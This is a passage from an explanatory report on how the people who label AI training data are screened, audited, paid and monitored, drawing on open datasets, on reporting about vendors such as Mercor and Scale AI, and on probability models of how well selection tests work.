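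The team also limited how often labelers could skip an item, to 5% of scoring tasks and 40% of ranking tasks. A limit keeps labelers from avoiding everything difficult, but if it is too strict, they may have to guess about subjects they don't know. The 40% limit is high, so the ranking data probably has fewer hard cases than the original prompts did.

Kocoń and colleagues write that this process laid the foundation for high agreement, but their account gives neither the pass mark nor an agreement rate. The team also machine-translated English preference datasets into Polish and used large language models to correct the translations, but kept only about 5% of these examples after people checked them.

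OpenAI checked labelers against its own gold labels throughout the work on PRM800K (2023). The labelers judged individual steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems, where an answer key is easier to defend than one for choices between two pieces of advice. OpenAI first gave every labeler the same 30 screening questions. In each later round, it gave every labeler some of the same solutions and compared the results with the gold labels. It collected almost 1.1 million labels but trained on about 800,000, leaving out those from the quality-control items and from tasks that labelers could not complete.

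### Checking labelers who are supposed to disagree

Meta released the Community Alignment dataset to help models serve people with different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes how 3,603 people in five countries chose among four answers according to their own opinions. Disagreement did not indicate poor work, so these agreement tests would not suit the dataset. Meta instead checked whether labelers were paying attention and could explain their choices.

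All labelers began with ten training tasks. Across the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. In one example, the prompt was a request for a school science essay, and the wrong answers were a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests. It also grouped labelers into queues of 500 people from one country and language, and a queue could start the main work only after its labelers had passed at least 85% of their attention tests.

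Attention tests made up 9.4% of tasks, so the average person saw only about one during the ten training tasks, and the two-failure rule can't have caught many people at that stage. The 85% threshold for the queue was also lenient. Someone who clicks at random has a one-in-four chance of passing a test with four answers, so if everyone else always passed, a fifth of the queue could click at random and the group would still reach 85%.

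The written explanations were a stronger check. During training, labelers gave a reason for every choice, and auditors from Meta and the vendor graded the reasons in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. At least 85% had to be of medium or high quality before a queue could continue. In the main phase, labelers explained 28% of their choices. Meta removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in text, or appeared to write their reasons with AI. Over the project, it removed more than 350 people for failing multiple checks.

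The audit also affected who could take part. Labelers wrote their explanations in English so that the vendor could grade them, and the vendor required some English even from people judging answers in Hindi or Italian. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may not represent places where people don't speak English. They also suspect that the requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education.

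Rules meant to catch careless labelers can also flag careful ones with unusual opinions. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a dataset about harmful images for which researchers flagged anyone who chose "Not harmful" more than 35 times, since such a person could otherwise pass the attention and consistency checks. This rule would flag a labeler who is hard to offend as well as one who clicked the same button throughout. The researchers reduced this risk by having people review the flagged labelers' comments, timing and mistakes.

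### Using a language model as an auditor

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check every explanation its labelers wrote. Human auditors can usually check only a sample, because reading explanations takes time. The dataset concerns AI assistants that act for a user, for example by writing an email. Labelers compared two versions of the assistant's message, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or omitted something useful, chose the better one, and explained why.

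The labelers came from Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Candidates needed a degree, fluent English, at least 200 earlier submissions and an approval rate of at least 99%. Each person could label only six items, so nobody could dominate the data, as individual labelers had in some earlier projects. The labeling page required an explanation of at least 12 words. It also warned people who saved an item in under 90 seconds or whose answers seemed inconsistent, for example because they preferred the only message they had marked as leaking information.

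The auditing model, Qwen3.6-27B, received the scenario, both messages and everything the labeler had entered. It carried out four checks:

- It scored the explanation from 1 to 5 for how specifically it compared the two messages.
- It worked out which message the explanation favored, so that the researchers could compare this with the labeler's choice.
- It looked for contradictions between the explanation and the boxes the labeler had ticked.
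- It checked whether the details mentioned in the explanation appeared in the scenario or the messages.

The researchers then reviewed labelers with many flagged explanations. If they confirmed that someone's work was poor, they removed all of it.

Checking every explanation can catch a labeler whose work is missing from a human auditor's sample. A model can also find errors in the reference answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study using data on Quran recitation, two sets of AI agents independently identified the same gold label as probably wrong without being asked to look for errors. People rechecked the label and corrected it. This was one error in a verse count, which has a definite answer, so it is weak evidence about how well models would audit opinions.

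PrivacyAlign includes evidence that models are unreliable when they make privacy judgments themselves. Without seeing any human labels, four leading models agreed only moderately about leaks (average kappa 0.47) and less about omissions (0.25). On a small set of items that the researchers had labeled carefully, the models' average kappa with the researchers was 0.45 for leaks and 0.29 for omissions, compared with 0.62 and 0.39 for the human labelers' majority vote. Tamber and colleagues told the auditing model to check the labeler's work and not to decide the correct answer, which is sensible because spotting a contradiction is easier than deciding what should be private.

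The auditor can still misjudge who is careless. Because it gives low scores to vague explanations, someone with good judgment who writes badly may score lower than someone who writes fluently about a poor choice. A labeler could also have another AI write a specific, consistent explanation for a random choice. Human review protects labelers who are flagged unfairly, but it doesn't catch careless labelers the auditor misses.

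Suppose 60 of 600 labelers are careless, and the auditor flags 80% of them along with 5% of the careful ones. The researchers review the 75 flagged labelers and correctly remove 48, but never review the other 12 careless ones. They could estimate how many they had missed by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged labelers. Tamber and colleagues don't mention such a sample or give the auditor's error rate in their description of the audit.

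In the final data, labelers agreed on 78.1% of preferences (kappa 0.606) and 78.4% of judgments about leaks (kappa 0.558). They agreed almost as often about omissions, 75.8% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.120. Labelers marked omissions in 16.5% of messages, and two people marking messages at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time. Labelers also could not see the emails and other records the assistant had used, so they often could not tell what a message had left out, and auditing their explanations could not supply that information.

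A second use of AI may have affected these rates. After labelers entered their first judgment, the page showed them an AI-written summary of the differences between the two messages and let them change their answers. This let them correct oversights without influencing their first judgment. But all of an item's labelers could revise their answers this way, so if the published rates use the revised answers, some of the agreement may come from the summaries.

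These projects measured agreement on different tasks and after different amounts of filtering, so a higher figure in the table does not mean that a project had better labelers.

| Dataset | Who labeled and how they got in | Checks during the work | What the project removed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 70 full-time workers from a pool of about 200; 90% on an entry test | Vendor inspected every item; researchers sampled at least 10% | Batches below 90% agreement | With researchers: 88–92% by the end. Between labelers: 82% on safety, 61–62% on comparisons |
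| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 US workers hired through Scale AI | Three to five labelers per answer; at least two human reviews | About half of all annotations | Weighted kappa for helpfulness: 0.465 at first, 0.791 at the end |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries; ten training tasks | Attention tests; audits of written reasons | More than 350 people | No target, because labelers gave their own opinions |
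| PLLuM | Internal staff and recruits from 70 applications; sample of the real work, then 100 gold items | Senior reviewers sampled every batch | Skipped items, up to 5% of scoring and 40% of ranking tasks | No figure given with the procedure |
| PrivacyAlign | 599 Prolific workers with degrees and strong records | AI audit of every explanation; human review of flagged labelers | All work by labelers whom reviewers confirmed as poor | Kappa: 0.606 on preferences, 0.558 on leaks, 0.120 on omissions |

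## How do data vendors select and supervise specialist labelers?

The teams behind the open datasets published their labels and described their checks. Commercial data vendors sell labels privately and require workers to keep their work confidential, so outsiders know about their methods only from company claims, workers' accounts and journalists' findings.

Vendors increasingly sell the work of doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists, often advertised as verified experts. That description can blur three claims: that a person holds the qualification they list, that they are good at the labeling task, and that the labels they deliver are accurate. A licensed cardiologist may never have written a scoring guide, and one who writes them well may still make mistakes when rushed. Most of the public evidence concerns the first claim and consists mainly of the vendors' own descriptions of their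 checks.

### Why developers wanted specialists

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge, translated into Chinese by 科技迷M (2026) as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. Dzieza traces the move to hiring professionals to developers' worry that progress was slowing. Models trained on ordinary ratings sounded intelligent but were too unreliable for professional work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write down what a good one contains.

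A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring answers to one prompt. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing one to designing the bar exam. A rubric for a memo on a contract dispute might give 4 points for the correct deadline for suing, 3 for citing the governing law and 3 for a clear recommendation. A person or another model scores each answer, and the total can serve as the reward in training.

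A mistake in a rubric can do more damage than a mistake in a comparison. If a lawyer writes the wrong deadline into a criterion worth 4 of 10 points, an answer with the right deadline can get at most 6, while an answer that repeats the lawyer's error can get all 10. Generating more answers doesn't average the error out, because the same faulty criterion applies to each.

Specialists also write problems that current models get wrong. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, describes experts writing clinical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems for this purpose, then correcting the model's answers. Such problems are getting harder to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for the vendor Surge AI, writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT answers them in half an hour.

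Older kinds of labeling continue alongside this work. Scale AI's *The human experts behind frontier AI* lists ranking model answers among the projects the company offers specialists in finance.

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI emailed the labelers who trained its chatbot, Grok, that it no longer needed most of its "generalist AI tutors". The team's Slack channel shrank from more than 1,500 members to just over 1,000 in a few hours, according to Business Insider reporting cited in The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The workers lost their jobs on a Friday evening, although xAI reportedly told them it would pay them until their contracts ended on November 30, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*.

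The next day xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold because they were "adding huge value". The post didn't support this claim with figures comparing the specialists' labels with the generalists'. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reported a pause in specialist hiring the following June, so the plan may not have lasted.

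### Pay and rank

Specialists can earn many times what general labelers do. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 US data workers surveyed by the nonprofit TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* summarizes a Bloomberg report that Surge AI offered up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of startup chief executives and venture capitalists. Most of the pay figures between these two come from Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023 that has supplied both OpenAI and Anthropic.

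| Work | Hourly pay | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers in the union survey | $15 (median) | Workers' own reports |
| Simple AI training tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's market estimate |
| AI trainers overall | $31 (average) | Mercor's summary of data from job sites |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Company advertisements |
| Finance specialists at Mercor | $60–180 | Company advertisements |
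| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Company advertisements |
| Startup chief executives and venture capitalists at Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | Journalists' finding |

Labelers described as experts are not always paid well. Fortune (2026) found Mercor advertisements offering bilingual experts as little as $10 an hour. Reports of Mercor's average pay vary. Fortune took a figure of $86 from the company's website in January 2026, Dagens PS later found $111 there, and chief executive Brendan Foody has put the average at around $125.

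Mercor's network is also much larger than its active workforce. The company says it has more than 100,000 professionals and pays them over $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, $4 million buys about 36,000 hours of work, or an average of 22 minutes a day for each member. Many members must therefore do little or no work on a typical day, and a vendor needs to see a fair amount of someone's work before it can judge its quality.

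Labelers also differ in their authority over other people's work. On the projects Dzieza describes, some people write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, a third group uses them to score a model's answers, and a fourth writes the ideal answer. Scale AI had "queue managers" who reviewed and approved submissions. GlobalLogic employs about 1,800 people, by the union's count, to rate and label for Google's AI products. Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that its staff include "super-raters", who work in teams under task leads.

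A higher-ranked reviewer does not necessarily know more about the subject. A reviewer without medical training can check that a cardiologist's rubric is clear and complete, but will probably miss a wrong drug dose.

### One applicant's route into Mercor

Katya (a pseudonym), one of the workers Dzieza interviewed, was out of work after AI took over much of content marketing. A LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor, where an AI called Melvin interviewed her by video. Her account covers what an applicant sees, and Mercor's published rules cover some of the rest.

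Applicants to Mercor first submit their details and a résumé. An AI then asks questions specific to the role, produces a transcript and evaluates the answers, according to the company's *AI Interview*. Most interviews take about 20 minutes. Some cover technical experience in depth, and others test language or reasoning. One applicant, Katya, thought the AI interviewer, Melvin, had read her résumé because it asked specific questions about it.

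Fortune reports that Mercor's staff review the interviews. But the index to Mercor's rules also lists automatic offers based on interview results, so the amount of human review may vary by project. The index also lists paid work trials, which resemble the screening tests in earlier projects more closely than interviews do because candidates complete a sample of the work. Katya described no trial between her interview and the offer she received a few weeks later.

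To accept an offer from Mercor, one applicant had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Applicants also verify their identity with a government document and a selfie, according to Mercor's glossary. If an applicant fails the background check, Mercor may revoke the contract before they start work.

Katya then joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers called the customer only "the client", and she never learned what the project was for. Mercor paused it two days after she started and canceled it a few days later.

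One Mercor worker received another offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed. Her job was to judge how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate in conversations that seemed to come from real users. Mercor's workers dealt with managers, while OpenAI's summarization labelers could question the researchers directly. Confidentiality rules also prevented Mercor's workers from learning the customer's name.

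### What does a low acceptance rate show?

Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, according to Bianet, a Turkish news site. Fortune reports that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, which would require 1.5 million to 3 million applicants at that rate. The number of people would be far smaller if Mercor counts each application separately, since someone who applies for 50 projects and gets one has a 2% acceptance rate.

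Even an accurate acceptance rate would show only what share of applicants Mercor turned away. A low rate improves the workforce only if people who score well in the interview also tend to label well. If 10% of applicants would make good labelers and interview scores were unrelated to labeling skill, about 10% of those accepted would be good labelers, whether Mercor took one applicant in two or one in a hundred.

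Bianet found PhD holders and experienced AI trainers on Reddit who had failed to get contracts and could see no pattern in who got them. Their complaints show that a strong credential is not enough to pass the interview, so it must also be selecting for something else. They can't show whether the interview works, because rejected applicants don't know how the successful ones performed.

Vendors' AI interviews may partly measure how well people speak. According to Bianet, the AI interviewers count words per minute and fillers such as "um", and try to judge how logically people think from their pacing and enunciation. Mercor describes its evaluation only in general terms and tells candidates to speak clearly and avoid long pauses. If fluency affects the score, the interview could favor a confident speaker over a careful expert who pauses to think, even though labelers do most of their work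 in writing, where such pauses do no harm.

Mercor lets candidates retake an interview up to three times. A weak candidate with an independent 20% chance of passing each attempt would have a 59% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. Mercor also reuses the result when another application requires the same interview, so one lucky pass could help someone get into several projects.

Mercor uses an AI to interview applicants and offers no human interview as an alternative. It defends the AI as consistent, fair and able to handle large numbers of people. Asking everyone the same kind of questions does make the process more consistent, but Mercor gives no evidence in its explanation of the interview that people with higher scores go on to produce better labels.

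### Monitoring and removal

Mercor describes its monitoring program, Insightful, as a time-tracking tool used on many projects. But Chris, a television writer whom Dzieza interviewed, said the program tracked everything he did on his computer, and a few minutes without typing prompted a message asking whether he had been working. Mercor could deduct time from his pay if the software classed it as unproductive. Vendors say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop cheating.

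Time records measure how long someone worked but not whether the work was right, and workers have reasons to falsify them. Chris saw colleagues post that they had gone over the target time on a difficult task, and by the next day they were gone. He began turning the tracker off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when he ran past the target.

Mercor cut a retail specialist's target from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. A worker paid $50 an hour who still needs eight hours but records only three and a half earns about $22 for each hour worked. The record would also make the shorter target look realistic, so a manager who relied on it could cut the target again without knowing that people were finishing the work unpaid.

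Long tasks make the usual quality checks expensive. Liu and colleagues suggested testing each labeler with a few tens of gold items (tasks with known answers), which is cheap if each takes a minute. Thirty specialist tasks of four hours each, at Mercor's average of $111 an hour, would cost about $13,300 per person, excluding the answer key. Vendors therefore have good reason to rely on credentials, interviews and reviewers, even though none of these measures accuracy as directly as gold items do.

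Workers often don't know how reviewers judge them. Mercor warns in its glossary that feedback on AI assessments and trials may be limited. Dzieza, quoted in Longreads, writes that people must satisfy each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics" to earn decent money. Victoria, a pseudonymous communications specialist who worked on a project for a leading AI developer, told Bianet that team leads rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines. She said colleagues feared that one poorly rated task could end their contracts.

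Keeping the standard secret makes cheating harder, but it also stops honest workers from correcting a misunderstanding. Labelers on OpenAI's book-summary project could answer a reviewer's criticism, but a worker whom the vendor simply removes gets no chance to respond.

Some removals are probably mistakes. Dagens PS reports a worker's claim that a platform closed their account over a false accusation of cheating and left $3,000 of work unpaid, though this is only one side of the dispute. The evidence from Scale AI is stronger because it comes from the company's own files, which anyone with a link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarizes Business Insider's finding that these files labeled workers "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and recorded that Scale had banned some by mistake. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped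 users from sharing documents publicly.

Collecting so much information about workers also creates risks. Bianet reports that a 2026 security breach exposed Mercor workers' recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots, and was followed by several class-action lawsuits. The same year, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring. Workers have also accused Surge AI, which runs the labeling platform DataAnnotation, of withholding wages and wrongly classing them as contractors. These cases are about the treatment of workers and don't show that their labels were poor.

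### Spam in Scale AI's expert program

The best-documented failure involves Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" program, which was supposed to supply Google with specialists to train its AI. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about the program covering March 2023 to April 2024. Landymore reports in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that these documents describe contributors flooding the program with spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

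Work on Remotasks, one of Scale's labeling platforms, often called for an advanced degree, but a former queue manager there told Inc. that nobody checked whether contributors had one. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. Other former contractors said that many spammers got paid, and that some whom Scale caught came back by disguising their location.

One of Scale's countermeasures was to exclude people from several countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This would have shut out honest specialists from those countries and done little to stop anyone who could hide their location. A degree check and a short sample task would have tested what the client had asked for.

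Scale's spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

The documents and the reply may both be right, because the documents concern the work labelers submitted and the reply concerns what Scale delivered after review. If 200 of 1,000 submissions are spam and reviewers remove 90% of it, 20 bad items remain among the 820 delivered, or 2.4%. If they remove only half, 11% of the delivered work is spam. The former queue manager told Inc. that there weren't enough people to track the spammers down, which suggests the higher figure is more likely, but this is one person's recollection. Scale could have supported its defense by publishing how much spam its reviewers caught and how much Google later found.

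The episode is strong evidence that a program with "experts" in its name can admit non-experts. It is weaker evidence about Scale today, because the documents end in April 2024.

### When labelers use chatbots

Mercor lets applicants use AI to check grammar and wording, but not to write answers or explanations, rate a model's responses or evaluate code. According to Dzieza, all the data companies forbid workers to cheat with AI, but his sources at these companies described a constant struggle to keep AI-generated material out.

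The retail specialist with the shrinking time limit admitted to breaking the rule. She had to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model would fail to fulfill. After Mercor cut her target time, she turned off Insightful, gave her draft to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked them how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

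When a specialist labeler uses a chatbot, the harm depends on what the chatbot does. Help with wording a request may do little damage, because anyone can run the request to check whether it defeats the model. If the chatbot writes the rubric, its errors could end up in the grading criteria, and the developer would be paying specialist rates to train a model on another model's mistakes.

Overlap items may not catch labelers who paste in a chatbot's judgment, because labelers who use the same chatbot will tend to agree. Gold items can catch them, but only where the chatbot gets the answer wrong.

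Scale's supervisors were told to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect AI-written text. Because detection is based on style, a worker can try to evade it by having the text reworded, as the retail specialist did. The program may also flag the work of a genuine expert who writes formally. Asking workers to explain a few decisions in a short conversation would be slower, but it would test whether they understood their answers.

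These accounts establish that some labelers on expert programs used chatbots, but not how many. Any vendor's count will miss labelers who successfully hide their chatbot use.

### Time limits and subjects outside a labeler's expertise

The union survey suggests that time pressure is common in US data work. More than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Overall, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics.

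AWU-CWA campaigns for better conditions, and the survey recorded workers' opinions without testing their labels. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour, so the results also apply more to general labelers than to Mercor's doctors. But specialists described similar pressure. Victoria said her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she received no pay for assignments that ran over. Higher hourly pay does not improve accuracy much if careful workers don't have enough time to finish.

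According to Android Authority, GlobalLogic used to instruct Google's raters to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to rate, for example in coding or mathematics. A rule like this protects accuracy but leaves difficult prompts unrated. Without it, raters have to guess or do research within the time limit.

Half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers, including one with a doctorate, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that the company did not treat them as respected professionals. In 2025, the union filed a federal complaint accusing GlobalLogic of banning discussion of pay on internal forums and firing Ricardo Levario, a task lead for super-raters, for raising the subject.

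GlobalLogic did not immediately comment on the complaint. Google replied that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers' compliance with a code of conduct. As Google described it, that audit covers how suppliers treat workers and does not measure how often the raters were right.

### Credentials, skill and accuracy

Mercor has published the most detail about background checks. In *Background Check*, Mercor promises to verify identity, credentials and criminal history. For finance and legal roles, the checks may include sanctions lists and professional disciplinary databases. The databases could reveal that a lawyer has been disbarred, but a clean record doesn't show that the lawyer knows the relevant area of law.

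A cleared check stays valid for five years, and Mercor reuses it for later projects that need the same type of check. A professional who lost their license in the second year could therefore remain cleared until the fifth, unless another check caught it. Readers also have to trust that Mercor follows the procedure it describes. The number of claimed qualifications it checked, and how many were false, would be more informative.

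Scale AI advertises "verified experts" and alumni of every Ivy League university on a sales page that does not explain what it verifies. GlobalLogic's *AI, ML & Data Ops Solutions*, also a sales page, promises high-quality evaluation by specialists. The Bulba documents are a reason to ask for evidence of labelers' expertise beyond such claims.

There is less evidence that labelers are skilled at the task itself. A paid trial on realistic work could provide it, as the sample tasks for the Polish PLLuM models did, if qualified people marked the results. Mercor's rules show that it uses trials, but the vendors' claims about selectivity and pedigree don't show how well the people who passed performed afterward.

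Neither the vendors' claims nor the reporting on them includes a measured error rate for delivered labels. An outside expert can reread the specialists' labels in HelpSteer3 and count the mistakes because NVIDIA released the dataset, but only the vendor and its customer can do this for labels sold privately.

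## Does stricter selection improve the labels and the trained model?

A strict test helps a developer only if the people who pass it label better and their better labels produce a better model. Developers have published almost no direct evidence on either point. Probability theory shows how well a test of a given length can sort candidates, and a few studies have examined the labelers who passed. Most of what researchers know about the effect on trained models comes from experiments that corrupted or cleaned the labels without changing who did the labeling.

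### How well can a short test sort people?

Meta's test of judgment for Llama 2 required candidates to match its team on at least 27 of 31 questions. Suppose a candidate would match the team on a share p of such questions in the long run, has the same chance on every question, and does no better or worse on one because of another. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 31 tosses of a weighted coin. The chance of passing is the sum, for k = 27 to 31, of

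C(31, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(31 − k)

where C(31, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 31. The table also gives the results for a test four times as long with the same 87% pass mark.

| Candidate's long-run agreement | Chance of passing 31 questions (27 needed) | Chance of passing 124 questions (108 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 23% | 3% |
| 85% | 49% | 31% |
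| 90% | 81% | 89% |

Most people at 75% fail the short test, but nearly a quarter of those at 80% pass and about a fifth of those at 90% fail. The share of weaker candidates among those who pass also depends on who applied. If nine in ten applicants are at 80% and the rest are at 90%, 72% of those who pass the short test are at 80%, compared with 21% for the longer test.

These calculations are somewhat idealized. If several questions concern the same prompt, someone who misreads it may miss them all, which makes the test less informative than 31 independent questions. Uneven difficulty has a smaller, opposite effect. The weakest assumption is that the test questions resemble the real work, since Meta's questions were probably clearer.

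Clear questions do make it easier to catch carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a labeler who judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. This labeler agrees with an expert at a rate of

(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how strongly careful people lean the same way as the expert. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are evenly split. If a fully careful labeler would match the expert 72% of the time, c is 0.44, and a labeler who is careful on only 80% of items would match about 68% of the time. Telling these two apart, with a 5% risk of either mistake, takes about 1,200 items. On clearer items, where the rates might be 95% and 86%, about 110 are enough.

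The researchers' calculations on four real preference datasets support the same conclusion. On three of the datasets, an inspector would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per person, even if the inspector knew exactly how the population divides on every item. The researchers consider this impractical for someone who produces 1,000 labels a week. They favor repeating items instead, because a careful person's consistency doesn't depend on whether other people agree. If careful labelers repeat their own choice 95% of the time, those who are careful on 80% of items will repeat theirs 86% of the time, and about 110 items are again enough to tell the two groups apart.

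### What does 72% agreement imply about accuracy?

In the simplest model of labeling errors, each labeler independently matches the one true label with probability a, so two labelers agree at this rate:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If their errors are independent, this implies that each labeler is right with probability a ≈ 0.83. A majority vote of three is then right about 92% of the time (a³ + 3a²(1 − a)). A researcher who is also right 83% of the time should match that majority on about 78% of comparisons (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17).

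Stiennon and colleagues measured this on the comparisons that enough people had labeled. A single label matched a researcher's 72% of the time, and the majority of three did so 77% of the time, close to the prediction. The five-point rise understates the benefit of voting because the researchers also make mistakes. In this model, even a perfect label would match a researcher's only 83% of the time, so a 77% match rate implies that the majority was right about 91% of the time.

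The result also counts against the explanation that labelers disagree only on pure matters of taste. If 44% of the comparisons were so clear that everyone agreed, and people split evenly by taste on the other 56%, two labelers would again agree 72% of the time. But a majority of three would also match a researcher only 72% of the time, because it would match on only half of the comparisons decided by taste.

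Agreement rates can't reveal errors that labelers and researchers share, so a high rate may measure only how often people make the popular choice.

Accuracy also varies from item to item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data are noisy, but that figure probably includes many close calls as well as clear errors. If 39% of the labels were wrong, a researcher who made no mistakes would match only 61% of them, yet Anthropic's researchers, who do make mistakes, matched about 63%.

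A more realistic model lets accuracy depend on how much the two answers differ in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labelers who pick the better answer with probability σ(skill × gap), where σ is the logistic function from the reward model's formula and the gap is the difference in quality. Tripling a labeler's skill from 1 to 3 raises their accuracy from 52% to 57% when the gap is 0.1, and from 73% to 95% when it is 1. When the gap is 3, a labeler with skill 1 is already right 95% of the time. Better labelers therefore help most with moderately difficult pairs, and a test of obvious cases would measure skill poorly.

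Majority voting also discards information when people legitimately differ. If two of three careful labelers prefer one answer, the vote records only the winner. A reward model trained on all three labels would instead learn to score that answer modestly higher, by log 2 (about 0.69 points). *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as standard practice and compares it with training on every label separately.

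### Does it help to choose or remove people?

Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve their reward model by filtering the data, but this generally made it less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing labelers with lower agreement rates did not help either. They report no figures for these trials.

The simple error model suggests why. Suppose a labeler matches the researchers only 65% of the time, the bottom of the range OpenAI reported. If the researchers are right 83% of the time, this labeler is right about 73% of the time. A majority vote of three such labelers would be right 82% of the time, nearly as often as one average labeler. Each weak label is thus worth perhaps a third of an average one, so discarding it only loses information.

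This is only weak evidence against screening. OpenAI had already turned away candidates who failed its training and dismissed the weakest labelers, so it was testing a further cut among fairly good labelers. Screening also happens before the developer has paid for the labels, so the developer can give a rejected candidate's work to somebody better, whereas filtering afterward shrinks the dataset.

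*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) is a rare published account of labeler selection with full pass rates. The researchers recruited 200 US workers on Mechanical Turk to judge summaries, all with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples, explained the task in their own words, and then judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary appeared in the article. A highlighted instruction in the last item told them to ignore the task and select particular answers.

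Despite their excellent records, 62 of the 200 missed that instruction. Only 26 passed the whole test, eight with no mistakes and 18 with one. The researchers then offered those 26 an hour of harder work, rating 40 summaries on a ten-point scale. Seven never started and seven gave up, which left 12 people, 6% of the applicants. Finding them cost $514, about $43 each.

The check that took the least effort was whether people followed a highlighted instruction. Excluding those who missed it raised average agreement on the qualification test, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.25 to 0.41. The hour of extra work selected mainly for persistence, since anyone who finished it stayed on the list. One of the 12 labelers agreed with the others so little that the researchers checked that person's activity logs.

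The highest kappa between any two of the 12 workers was 0.55, while three specialist researchers doing the same task reached no more than 0.27. But when the study compared some of the workers' judgments with experts', the match was disappointing, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness. The study did not train a model on the workers' labels.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to judge people when nobody can give them a test. Chatbot companies sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better, but they can't slip gold items into the user's own conversation. Cai and Li would take the two answers from models of unequal strength. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. In their formula, a user picks the stronger model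 with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick that model. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and one with an attentiveness of 0.2 in about 27. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until the estimates settle. The company can then discard the labels of those who score lowest.

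Cai and Li tested stricter selection on 400 simulated users, each making 50 comparisons. They trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. The best cut-off was stricter when more of the users were careless. When both answers in a comparison came from the same model, the method could not distinguish careless users from attentive ones and filtering gave no gain, although removing the users who were actually careless would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

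The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so the experiment shows what the method can do against random clicking. The method would miss an attentive user who reliably prefers flattery, and might penalize one whose questions suit the weaker model. Still, the result helps explain OpenAI's. In one simulated population, a fifth of the users chose at random on 80% of their comparisons, so their labels were nearly useless. OpenAI's remaining labelers were much better than that. Removing labelers probably helps when the worst of them are near chance, and does little once a basic check has removed those.

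### How much do bad labels harm the model?

Experiments with artificial errors can indicate how much a developer would gain from better labelers. Whether the results look reassuring or worrying depends on what the researchers measured.

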